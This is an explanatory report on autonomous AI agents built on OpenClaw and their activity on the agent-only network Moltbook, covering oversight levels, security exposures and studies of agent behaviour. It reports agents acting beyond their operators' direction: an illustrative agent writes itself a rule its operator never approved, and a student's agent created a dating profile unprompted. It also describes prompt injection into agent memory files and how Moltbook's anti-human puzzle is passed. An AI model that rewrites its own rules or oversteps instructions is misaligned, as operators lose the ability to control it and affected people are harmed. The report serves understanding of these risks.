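# Autonomous AI agents in unsupervised social networks and professional roles: what deployments so far have shown

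## What is an autonomous agent, and when is it unsupervised?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot asked to move a meeting suggests the wording of an email, while an agent with access to the calendar and email account moves the meeting and sends the email. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and lets it run. Since early 2026, operators have let large numbers of agents post on Moltbook (a social network for agents), join online communities that people had built for themselves, run small businesses and do work that employees used to do. Often nobody checked an action before the agent took it.

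Definitions of "agent" vary. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of agents with their own email accounts, uses the term for a system built on a language model that can plan and act towards a goal over many iterations, but leaves open where an advanced assistant ends and an agent begins. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability and from agency, which depends largely on what the agent's tools allow it to do. A program that runs unwatched in the background all day with only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and low agency, while a much more powerful agent that asks before every step has low autonomy and high agency. An agent is therefore unsupervised because someone chose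 to leave it alone, not because its model is capable.

Simulated societies came before working agents. Park and colleagues (2023) filled a small virtual town with 25 characters, each run by a language model, and nothing the characters did had effects outside the simulation. Chirper put language-model agents on a social network of their own, and *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) places it among the forerunners of Moltbook. OpenClaw, the software on which most Moltbook agents run, gave agents access to their operators' real accounts and files. It is free, open-source code that connects a language model of the operator's choice to messaging apps, files and a command line. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark complaints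 from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and it became OpenClaw on 30 January. That day, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reported that the project had over 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is a bookmark and not an installation. By early March it had 247,000. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026.

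### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent started a run when somebody sent it a message or when a timer called the heartbeat went off. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for some Anthropic logins. At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a fixed message in place of a user's message, with instructions to read a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, avoid reviving tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a set code word if nothing needs attention. The software normally hides a reply that consists of the code word, so the operator doesn't see it.

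According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation, the software then assembles the text that the model will read, the model produces its output, tools carry out whatever the output requests, and the software stores the result. A language model retains nothing from one run to the next, so apart from the choice of model, most of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another has to be in the assembled text. SOUL.md holds the agent's personality and standing instructions, AGENTS.md holds working rules, USER.md holds facts about the operator, and MEMORY.md holds whatever the agent has noted as worth keeping. A dated file holds each day's raw notes. Each skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, stored in a file called SKILL.md that the agent opens when it needs that skill.

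Moltbook's skill file shows how these parts work together. An operator signed up by sending the agent a link to the file. According to Willison, the file contained commands for installing the skill and registering an account, and an entry for the agent to add to its heartbeat checklist. Under that entry, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch another file from moltbook.com, follow its instructions, and record the time.

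Suppose the timer goes off at two in the afternoon and the last visit was at nine. The model reads the checklist and the noted time, then outputs a request to fetch the file. A model produces only text, some of which is formatted as a request to use a tool. The OpenClaw software checks that the request has the right form, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which may then output another request, such as one to post a comment under a thread, or end the run. The software saves the transcript, and the agent writes the new time in its notes, perhaps with a line about a thread on email filters. The next run can start from the transcript and the notes.

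OpenClaw has since rebuilt the timer, though the rest of the cycle is much the same. According to its *Heartbeat migration* documentation, a scheduled check is now an ordinary automation job, new installations get one called "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md.

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and were surprised at how rarely the agents directed their own work. An agent like this could, in principle, write itself a to-do list, work through it every half hour and keep adding new items indefinitely. Instead, people started most of the actions, and the agents mostly came back to their operators for detailed instructions, even after an operator had told one of them to act on its own. Part of the reason may be that heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to fire in the version they were using. But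 after an upgrade on 10 February, the researchers still saw no self-direction of this kind without explicit instructions. Six agents on two models from early 2026 can't establish how later agents behave, but they are a reason not to assume that "autonomous" means "self-starting".

### Files that the agent can rewrite

The operator writes the first version of these files or accepts the one that comes with the software, and the agent can change them afterwards. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* describes the file as the agent's "to evolve", but the agent is supposed to tell the user about any change. Under the template for working rules, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, an agent that learns a lesson should update AGENTS.md itself, its notes on tools, or the relevant skill. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined the code of a June 2026 version, reports that the software controls which files go into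 the model's instructions, while the model can write their contents.

Such an edit changes what the language model reads before it acts, not the model itself. Suppose an operator complains on Monday that the agent bothered her with a trivial question, and the agent adds the line "Do not ask about routine emails" to AGENTS.md. On Tuesday the software gives the model that line alongside the operator's own rules, in the same plain text. By Friday the agent may be answering emails that she would have wanted to see, because of a rule she never wrote and may never have read. It is hard to say afterwards whose decision this was, because nobody did anything unusual.

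Outsiders can exploit the same feature. *ASTELD* (2026) points out that anyone who gets text into SOUL.md or MEMORY.md can make lasting changes to an agent's behaviour, because the software loads both files at start-up. One way to do this is prompt injection, which means planting text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) classes the limits in SOUL.md as soft constraints, because they depend entirely on how the model interprets them. A hard constraint is a check in the software that blocks the action whatever the model outputs. The instruction in the AGENTS.md template to check with the operator before sending an email or posting in public is a soft constraint, however firmly it is worded. OpenClaw also offers hard constraints. Its *Exec approvals* documentation lists settings for commands on the operator's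 computer, which range from blocking every command, to asking about any command that is not on an approved list, to running everything without a prompt. Two operators with identical SOUL.md files can therefore have very different amounts of control over their agents.

### Degrees of oversight

Engineers were grading levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named for the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. A coarser scale is mostly enough for judging deployments, and a simple example can illustrate it: a client emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to three o'clock.

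With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. For example, the agent checks the calendar and drafts a reply, but the reply isn't sent until the operator presses "send". If the calendar was out of date, she can catch the error. But she has to be available, and she has to read every draft carefully, even the fortieth of the day.

With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the agent sends a client a reply immediately, and a copy appears on the operator's screen. If the reply gives the wrong time, she cannot unsend it, but she can stop the agent before it repeats the mistake with other clients. This works only while she is watching, and it protects well against repeated mistakes but poorly against a single serious one.

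An agent is unsupervised, in the sense used here, when nobody is checking its actions in time to prevent mistakes, even if it has a stop button. For example, it might answer a client at three in the morning, and its operator might not read the log until Friday, if at all. Reviewing the log may let her apologise to the client and improve the instructions, but by then the reply has already been sent.

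Real arrangements mix degrees of supervision. The agents that Shapira and colleagues set up replied to routine emails on their own and passed unusual or suspicious ones to their operators. This is close to the "approver" level in the five-level scheme, where the agent contacts the user only in certain situations. The weakness is that the agents decided which emails to pass on, and the same researchers judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. If an agent mistakes a suspicious email for a routine one, the operator is not asked about it.

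*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, repeats a claim from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may well be true if autonomy means the competence to handle anything without help. But if it means that nobody approves or watches what the agent does, an operator can already create one by changing some settings. No scale can show how closely people at work actually watch their agents, so researchers have to measure it.

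### The parties

When the reply to the client goes wrong, up to five parties may have had a part in it:

- The operator set up the agent, wrote or accepted its instructions, and chose how much to oversee.
- The model developer trained the language model inside the agent.
- The maker of the agent software, in this case the OpenClaw Foundation and its contributors, wrote the loop, the template files and the default settings.
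- The platform is the site or service on which the agent acts: an email provider here, elsewhere Moltbook or GitHub.
- The affected third party is the client who turned up at the wrong time.

Some of these roles have other names in the literature. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" for the operator, "provider" for the organisation that supplies the model, and "non-owner" for anyone who deals with the agent without having administrative control over it. An affected third party, by contrast, may never have dealt with the agent. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for a user who directs the work at every stage, which is nearly the opposite of someone who starts an agent and leaves it to run unattended.

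One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that uses its own model to run its own shop is both model developer and operator. A venue can also direct the agents it hosts. Under Moltbook's original skill file, agents fetched new instructions from the site every few hours and followed them. Willison noted at the time that everyone was trusting the site's owner not to abuse this, and trusting that nobody would break in. The list leaves out the agent because, although it can cause harm, it has no money to pay for the damage, and when Shapira and colleagues write of responsibility, they mean that of people and institutions.

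### Three kinds of evidence

What anyone knows about these deployments comes from measured logs, from organisations' statements about themselves, and from reports of single incidents.

Sodano and colleagues collected 235,572 posts and 1,540,238 comments by 39,924 accounts from Moltbook's public pages. The median account had written one comment and the busiest more than 120,000. Such data are good for counts like these but give little indication of why any given comment was written, because a post looks the same on the site whether an agent produced it after a heartbeat or an operator dictated it word for word. Sodano and colleagues describe a system without direct human participation, but their data cannot test that assumption. Laboratory logs are more useful for this purpose because they can include what the operators said to the agents, and Shapira and colleagues published their chat logs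 in full. But their twenty participants were encouraged to try to break the agents, so the study can show that a failure is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

Only an organisation can know some facts about its service, such as how many accounts have registered or how many customer requests its agents closed last month. It also chooses what to count and when to publish. Shapira and colleagues cite a figure of 2.6 million registered agents for Moltbook's first weeks, about 65 times the number of accounts in the data of Sodano and colleagues. Both numbers may be correct, since registered agents may never post and a collection of public pages can miss accounts, but the larger number alone would give readers a very different impression of Moltbook. Software documentation belongs in this category too. It is reliable on what the makers intended, but the missed heartbeats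 in the laboratory show that software doesn't always work as intended.

Incident reports give the most detail but the least information about frequency. Willison links to an account of an agent that haggled with several car dealers by email and bought its operator a car. Few people would write up an agent that tried this and failed. Complaints can also leave unclear whether an agent exceeded its instructions. In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, said that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening matches without his explicit direction. He also said he had set the agent up to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents. Outsiders would need the exact wording of his instructions, and a log they have not seen, to tell whether the agent overstepped them or followed a loose one. A report like his can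 show that something happened once, if it is accurate, but even ten such reports would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running at the time without incident.

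## What happened on Moltbook, the social network for agents?

Moltbook is a forum built like Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, upvotes and topic communities called submolts. Only AI agents may post, comment or vote, though people can read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and said that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, because an AI assistant had built the site under his direction. His agent Clawd Clawderberg then did much of the daily work. According to ETV Bharat's *Moltbook* (2026), the agent welcomed new accounts, removed spam and banned offenders.

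### From launch to sale in six weeks

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post on Moltbook on 27 January, the day before the official launch, 44 on the 28th and about 400 on the 29th. On 30 January there were about 7,400 posts and 57,600 comments, and agents created 4,464 submolts. Of the 4,532 submolts that existed the next morning, only 486 contained a post.

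Much of the attention came from screenshots, including some that showed agents remarking that humans were taking screenshots of them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Within days he called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their own computers. A cryptocurrency token named MOLT, which appeared alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in 24 hours.

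Moltbook's database was open to outsiders. On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline temporarily to fix the fault and reset agents' login keys. On 2 February the cloud security firm Wiz described a similar exposure. Its researchers had been able to read and change the site's live data, which included 1.5 million login keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook closed the gap within hours of their report. Anyone who had found the keys earlier could have posted as somebody else's agent. Every study of Moltbook includes posts from those days, which may not have come from the agents named on them.

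In February the site added rules for new accounts and a puzzle meant to keep people out, which a language model can solve faster than a person can. Critics pointed out that a person could have a model solve it. On 10 March Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month earlier Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he did not find the site "particularly interesting". Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that activity had peaked before the sale, on 11 February, with 33,790 active agents, and then declined steadily.

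Moltbook was still running in early October. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the longest record of it. The paper's October revision covers 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents in 33,324 submolts, collected from 27 January to 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. Two-thirds of all the agents that ever posted or commented were active in the peak week. By the end of the period, agents were still adding about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. From June onwards, the researchers' program caught only about 85% of new posts as they appeared, but that loss is far too small to explain a tenfold fall.

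### Why the counts differ

The largest figures for Moltbook count registrations. The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity* reported totals of 35,000, then 150,000, then 1,146,946 as registrations rose. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February and 2,895,874 by June. Creating an account took one request to the site, with no login, and Wiz found nothing to stop a script from creating accounts in bulk, so the total shows only how many times programs requested an account.

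Wiz could also see that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 agents each. The average doesn't show how many agents a typical owner had, since a handful of people running scripts could produce it even if everyone else had one agent.

The count of 184,909 covers agents that visibly did something. De Marzo and colleagues give this as 12% of registered accounts, but they divide the October count of active agents by the February count of registered accounts. Against the June total, it is about 6%. In June the site also claimed 206,839 agents that a human owner had verified. These may not be the same agents, but judging by both figures, the site seems to have had a real population of around 200,000 over its life, most of which was gone by the autumn.

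Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms on Moltbook, but their data don't establish this. They found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to Moltbook profiles, all but eight of them with exactly one agent. However, one person can have several X accounts. Some 71% of these accounts had neither a picture nor a description, as one would expect if somebody had opened them just to register agents, but also if they belonged to people who never use X. The finding seems to contradict Wiz's, but the two counts cover different things. Wiz counted the owners of everything registered by early February, most of which never posted, while the X accounts belong to profiles collected up to 9 March.

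Even researchers who counted the same visible activity got different totals. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,040 posts, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers 290,251. Both teams stopped collecting on 8 February.

| Dataset | Last day covered | Accounts seen | Posts | Comments | Posts with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
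| Holtz | 31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 95% |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 | 192,410 | 93% |
| Li and colleagues | 8 February | 38,830 posting, 18,285 commenting | 290,251 | 1.8 million | 81% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 120,852 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 40% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 184,909 | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 44%, without spam-flooded posts |

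The fall in the last column is probably partly real, because posts increased faster than comments in February, but some of it must come from differences in how each group collected its data. Percentages from the smaller datasets describe only the part of Moltbook that those researchers collected.

### The resemblance to Reddit

De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook with figures from earlier research on Reddit and Twitter. They first excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. This removed 0.8% of posts but about 10 million comments, roughly half of the total.

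On both sites, most posts get few or no comments and a small number get an enormous quantity. The usual description of this heavy tail is a power law, in which the share of posts with x comments falls as x to the power −α, so a larger α makes giant threads rarer. For Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments, the fitted α was 2.22, against 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. If the fit were exact, one in 17 of those Moltbook threads would reach 1,000 comments, compared with one in five to eight on Reddit. The fit is only approximate, and over the full eight months a lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, matched the tail better. Posts are spread just as unevenly across submolts, with most of them in a few.

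Threads on Moltbook are shallow. Among those with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments long and rarely more than seven. Depth rises roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1, and width, the largest number of comments at any one level, rises roughly as the number of comments to the power 1.1. A thread with ten times as many comments is therefore about 13 times as wide but only about 1.3 times as deep.

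Attention to Moltbook posts fades with age, much as Asur and colleagues found on Twitter in 2011. De Marzo and colleagues compared each post's comment total with its total half an hour earlier, then averaged the growth over all posts of the same age. The growth rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to age. With the fitted exponent of −1.23, a ten-hour-old post grows about a seventeenth as fast as a one-hour-old post, compared with a tenth under an exact inverse law. The pattern lasted beyond the launch, with posts from February to August following nearly the same curve.

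Average upvotes rise more slowly with the size of the discussion on Moltbook than on Reddit. They grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, rather than in direct proportion as on Reddit. Moltbook posts with 100 comments therefore get about 6.2 times as many upvotes on average as posts with 10 comments, compared with about ten times on Reddit. Posts with 1,000 comments get about 38 times as many as posts with 10, compared with 100 times on Reddit.

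De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- Downvotes might be hiding in the large discussions, but they were only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes.
- Agents might be voting for well-known authors, but the exponent stayed below 1 among authors of low, middle and high standing.
- Upvotes might stop arriving while comments continue, but posts compared at the same age gave an exponent of about 0.67, even further from 1.
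- Arguments might attract replies without approval, but discussions with more agreement in them showed a slightly larger shortfall.

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the instructions given to agents were a cause. The checklist that agents fetched from the site told them to comment, but for a long time only recommended upvoting. That may explain why upvotes were few, but it can't explain the exponent by itself, because a general reluctance to vote would lower the count by the same proportion in small and large discussions. Repeat commenting is another possible cause, which none of the four tests addressed. If an agent can vote only once on a post but comment on it many times, a thread where a few agents comment repeatedly will have few votes relative to its comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 cases of one agent leaving five or more comments under another agent's post, but it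 is unclear whether that is common enough to produce an exponent of 0.79.

### Signs of real exchange

Holtz found little back-and-forth in Moltbook's first three and a half days. Comments had a mean depth of 1.07, where a direct reply to a post has a depth of 1 and a reply to that reply has a depth of 2. Agents left 93.5% of comments unanswered. Of all messages, 34.1% were exact copies of others, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%.

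Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same over 40 days. In 85.6% of threads with any comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds. An agent that checks the site every half hour could occasionally comment that quickly by chance, but the overall pattern suggests that programs were watching the feed. The most active account carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a language model to have read anything in between.

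Reciprocity measures whether agents that receive a comment ever return one. Holtz put it at 0.197, so about a fifth of the links from one agent to another also ran the other way. Zerhoudi and colleagues got 3.3%, and Price and colleagues, who could see only direct comments on posts, got about 1%. These figures may be lower than Holtz's because the population had grown, which made a second meeting less likely, and most agents had left, rather than because agents had become less sociable. Of those with at least five actions, 92.7% had gone silent two days or more before the 40 days ended. For comparison with people, Holtz cites 30 to 70% for some human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote 22% for Twitter, but that is the share of users who follow each other back, which takes one click and no conversation.

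Li and colleagues tested whether agents influence one another. They turned each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. In one test, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least upvoted, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the successful ones. On average the posts didn't, and the results were almost identical when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. They also compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on somebody else's post with its 20 posts afterwards, and found that the later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on.

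The second test includes only agents with at least 40 posts, and the data cover less than two weeks, so the result mostly concerns very prolific accounts, which are also the most likely to be simple scripts. There is still reason to expect the same result more widely, because a vote can't change an OpenClaw agent's habits unless the agent records it in its files.

Li and colleagues also found that only a handful of agents were influential on any given day, and that these agents changed from one day to the next. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen drew comments, and only one drew valid recommendations, which disagreed with each other. This is a weak test of shared memory, because most posts on Moltbook at the time got little response regardless of topic.

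Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates to classify how comments related to what they answered. It classified 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection and 0.01% as disagreement. Some communities did not discuss the topics they were named after. The travel submolt had no posts about travel, and the chess submolt covered many other subjects but not chess.

The agents did respond to the site's own instructions. On 8 February Moltbook capped what a new agent could do on its first day, and average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Posts fell by 48% when the site redesigned its checklist around 1 March. The population of agents was changing fast in those weeks, so these before-and-after comparisons can't isolate each cause. For example, posts rose by 160% when the site introduced its puzzle on 25 February, and the puzzle is very unlikely to have caused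 that. The evidence for the cap's effect is much stronger, because the change was large, immediate and confined to the actions that the rule limited.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies of Moltbook mostly don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues measure large-scale patterns, such as how comments are spread over posts and how quickly interest fades. The more sceptical studies measure how individual agents interact with each other. Holtz also found the familiar large-scale patterns, including a network in which any two agents were on average about three links apart, but he warned that such patterns arise in many systems where nobody is socialising. A feed that puts popular posts at the top is enough to give a few posts most of the comments, even if no agent ever reads a reply.

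De Marzo and colleagues found that deep threads on Moltbook tend to be narrow and wide threads shallow, in almost the same mathematical relation as on Reddit. They traced the Moltbook pattern to the fact that depth barely changes as threads grow, so width has to absorb nearly all the growth. The similarity to Reddit's curve is therefore not evidence that the conversations themselves are alike.

On thread depth, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 85.6% of threads flat, while De Marzo and colleagues found only 13.2%. De Marzo and colleagues counted only threads with at least 25 comments, whereas the typical commented thread on Moltbook had two commenters. Zerhoudi and colleagues missed some nested replies in the threads they collected, so their figure is probably somewhat too high.

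De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents following majorities and gravitating to popular posts, which is a form of social influence, but Li and colleagues found no influence. Both can be right, because the first claim is about where an agent comments and the second is about what it writes afterwards.

None of the sceptical studies has data from after 9 March, and De Marzo and colleagues report no reciprocity figure. They found that thread depths clustered around one value at launch but later around two values, so the structure of discussions has changed since the early studies. The agents still posting in October are a small remnant of the February crowd, and they may talk to each other either more or less than that crowd did.

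## How much of what agents did on Moltbook was their own doing?

When an agent on Moltbook posts a complaint about its operator, visitors to the site see only the post and can't tell how much the operator had to do with it. The operator may have typed the complaint and told the agent to publish it word for word, put a line about a sulky personality in SOUL.md and left the rest to the model, or sent the agent the sign-up link and forgotten about it. Attribution means working out whether an act came from the agent itself or from a person directing it. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) quotes the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly calling this "close to impossible to measure". Posts reach Moltbook through its API, the interface that programs use, and nothing in a request shows what produced the text.

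Many posts were partly the agent's own doing and partly a human's. A reporter named Eve told her agent, EveMolty, to read Moltbook and then ask other agents how they used a network for bots. The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves* (2026) includes one resulting post, headed "Telemetry or Trust Theater? Show Your Agent Infrastructure Receipts", which the model worded itself after Eve had chosen the subject and occasion.

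Moltbook prompted even the agents that nobody directed. Its skill file suggested that they share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about life as an agent. An agent that posted about being an agent may have been following that suggestion.

### People who posted as agents

In early February, Wired reporter Reece Rogers joined Moltbook posing as an agent called ReeceMolty. He posted without breaking in, by sending the site the same commands an agent would send. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* also describes this test. O'Reilly obtained a verified Moltbook account in the name of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Gal Nagli of Wiz, the firm that had found the exposed login keys, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

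These tests show that people could post as agents, but not how many did. When Andrej Karpathy toned down his early praise of the site, he wrote that many posts were fakes designed to turn attention into advertising revenue.

In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle meant to keep such people out. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for getting past it. The site returns a short arithmetic problem written in words, with stray symbols in the text. The agent must identify the two numbers and the operation, then submit the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. Ten failures lead to a suspension.

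Five minutes is probably long enough for a person to solve the problem without a model's help. Making the problem much harder would not fix a bigger weakness, which is that it tests whoever submits the post, not whoever thought of it. An agent told to publish its operator's manifesto can solve the problem as easily as an agent that wrote its own. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a stronger test, in which one agent writes a new, dense passage with questions that another agent must answer. This might exclude simple scripts as well as people, but it also would not detect whether an operator had dictated the post.

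### Li's timing method

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Ning Li of Tsinghua University thought the heartbeat, the timer that prompts agents to act, could help resolve this. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person posts whenever that person chooses. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) therefore measured how evenly agents posted and ignored what they wrote.

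For each account with at least five posts, the method measures the gaps between consecutive posts and drops any gap shorter than a second. It leaves out comments, because an agent may comment in reaction to something rather than on a schedule. It then divides the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean to get the coefficient of variation, which measures how uneven the gaps are.

Suppose one agent posts at gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.02. Another agent has gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 10 and 1.5 hours, which give a mean of 3.0, a standard deviation of about 4.1 and a coefficient of about 1.4. Li would classify the first agent as autonomous because its coefficient is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced because its coefficient is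 above 1.0.

Li's data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, up to 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts (18%) had enough posts to classify. Li's method labelled 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Accounts labelled autonomous therefore make up 2.7% of all accounts in the data, and those labelled human-influenced make up 9.6%.

The paper also gives a figure of 36.9% "overall" for irregular accounts, which is left over from an earlier version. For the draft of 7 February, Li used a shorter period of data, included accounts with only three posts, and classed 2,877 of 7,807 accounts as irregular. The revised rules and longer period raised the share to 54.8%, but one comparison kept the old figure. The leftover figure is a minor error, but the 18-point change is more worrying because it shows how much the headline result depends on which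 accounts and days are included.

### What even gaps can show

Moltbook's skill file told agents to visit every four hours or more, but not to post on every visit. If an agent that nobody touched visited exactly every four hours and posted at random on half of its visits, its coefficient over a long run would be about 0.71, in the unclear range. In general, if the agent posts on a share p of its visits, the coefficient tends towards the square root of 1 − p, so it falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of them. The gaps between posts would be even more uneven if the agent missed heartbeats, which Shapira and colleagues often saw in their laboratory, or if it ran on a laptop that its owner closed at night.

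The opposite error is just as easy to make. A script that publishes a person's advertisements every two hours would score close to zero and count as autonomous. Such scripts may have been common, because the accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while a four-hour timer allows only six visits. Two posts per visit wouldn't explain the difference, because the gaps would then alternate between very short and very long, and the coefficient would be near 1. Many of these accounts were evidently on some other schedule. Regular gaps are good evidence of a timer, but the timer may be running a person's script.

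Li compared agents' timing with two other signs of human involvement, ownership and content. In the draft of 7 February, X accounts with no followers owned 18.3% of the agents with the most regular timing and 28.5% of those with the most irregular. A score for promotional or scripted-sounding content doubled from the most regular group to the most irregular. Li took this agreement as validation. In the version of 12 February, which used more data and a cruder content score, neither ownership nor content had a significant association with timing. Li then argued that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be so, but the comparison doesn't test the method if both agreement and disagreement count as support for it.

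### The shutdown as a natural experiment

That left the shutdown after the security breach as the main validation. The site had reset every login key, so operators had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li concluded that the human-operated agents had come back first.

But every agent needed its operator to reconnect it at that moment, even an agent that had always been left to itself. An early return shows that someone was paying attention that day, but it doesn't show that they dictated the agent's posts. An owner might reconnect her agent within the hour because she enjoys watching what it does on its own.

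Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February had regular timing, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li attributes the rise to heartbeat-driven agents, which needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people did. Both numbers could be right, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the two explanations contradict each other.

A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself makes an account look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two days, is cut off for 44 hours, and then posts on schedule for another day would have a coefficient of about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not this one. Any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has that long gap in its record, so we would expect a high share of irregular accounts among the early returners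 even if no operator had told an agent what to post.

The dates of the outage are also uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end, 31 January at 17:35 and 3 February at 13:25, are about 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, the date Li gives in another passage, would fit 44 hours. With either start date, the site should have been down throughout 2 February, but Li's data include 101 comments from that day by four very active accounts. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also collected posts from Moltbook that day, so the site seems to have been at least partly working.

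Li acknowledges that there were no posts of known origin to check the method against, and that the paper went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools. Li suggests addressing the first problem with an experiment in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. Until someone runs it, the 54.8% is best read as the share of frequent posters with uneven timing.

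### Scripts and owners

Timing is much better evidence of coordination between accounts. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. On 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together on so many posts, so a common script is by far the best explanation. It is less clear whether one person ran it, since the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

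The 32% figure applies to only part of the fourteen days. Agents left 3.86 million comments over the full period, and the four accounts' known comments make up only 3.4% of them. Li also reports that the accounts' share fell to 0.5% after 5 February, but by then the collection favoured busy, popular threads, whereas these accounts had mostly targeted posts with few upvotes.

Other researchers found coordination too. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) documented campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) checked 174,458 active agents for abnormal traffic, rapid bursts, duplicated content and synchronised posting. It found at least one of these signs in 66.1% of them and called those accounts puppets.

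The 66.1% and Li's 54.8% don't measure the same thing, because Li and Lu and colleagues interpret bursts differently. A burst followed by a long silence raises the coefficient of variation, which Li takes as a sign that a person is prompting the agent. Lu and colleagues take bursts as a sign of automated coordination. A person may be behind both, but writing posts one at a time is a very different kind of involvement from starting a script.

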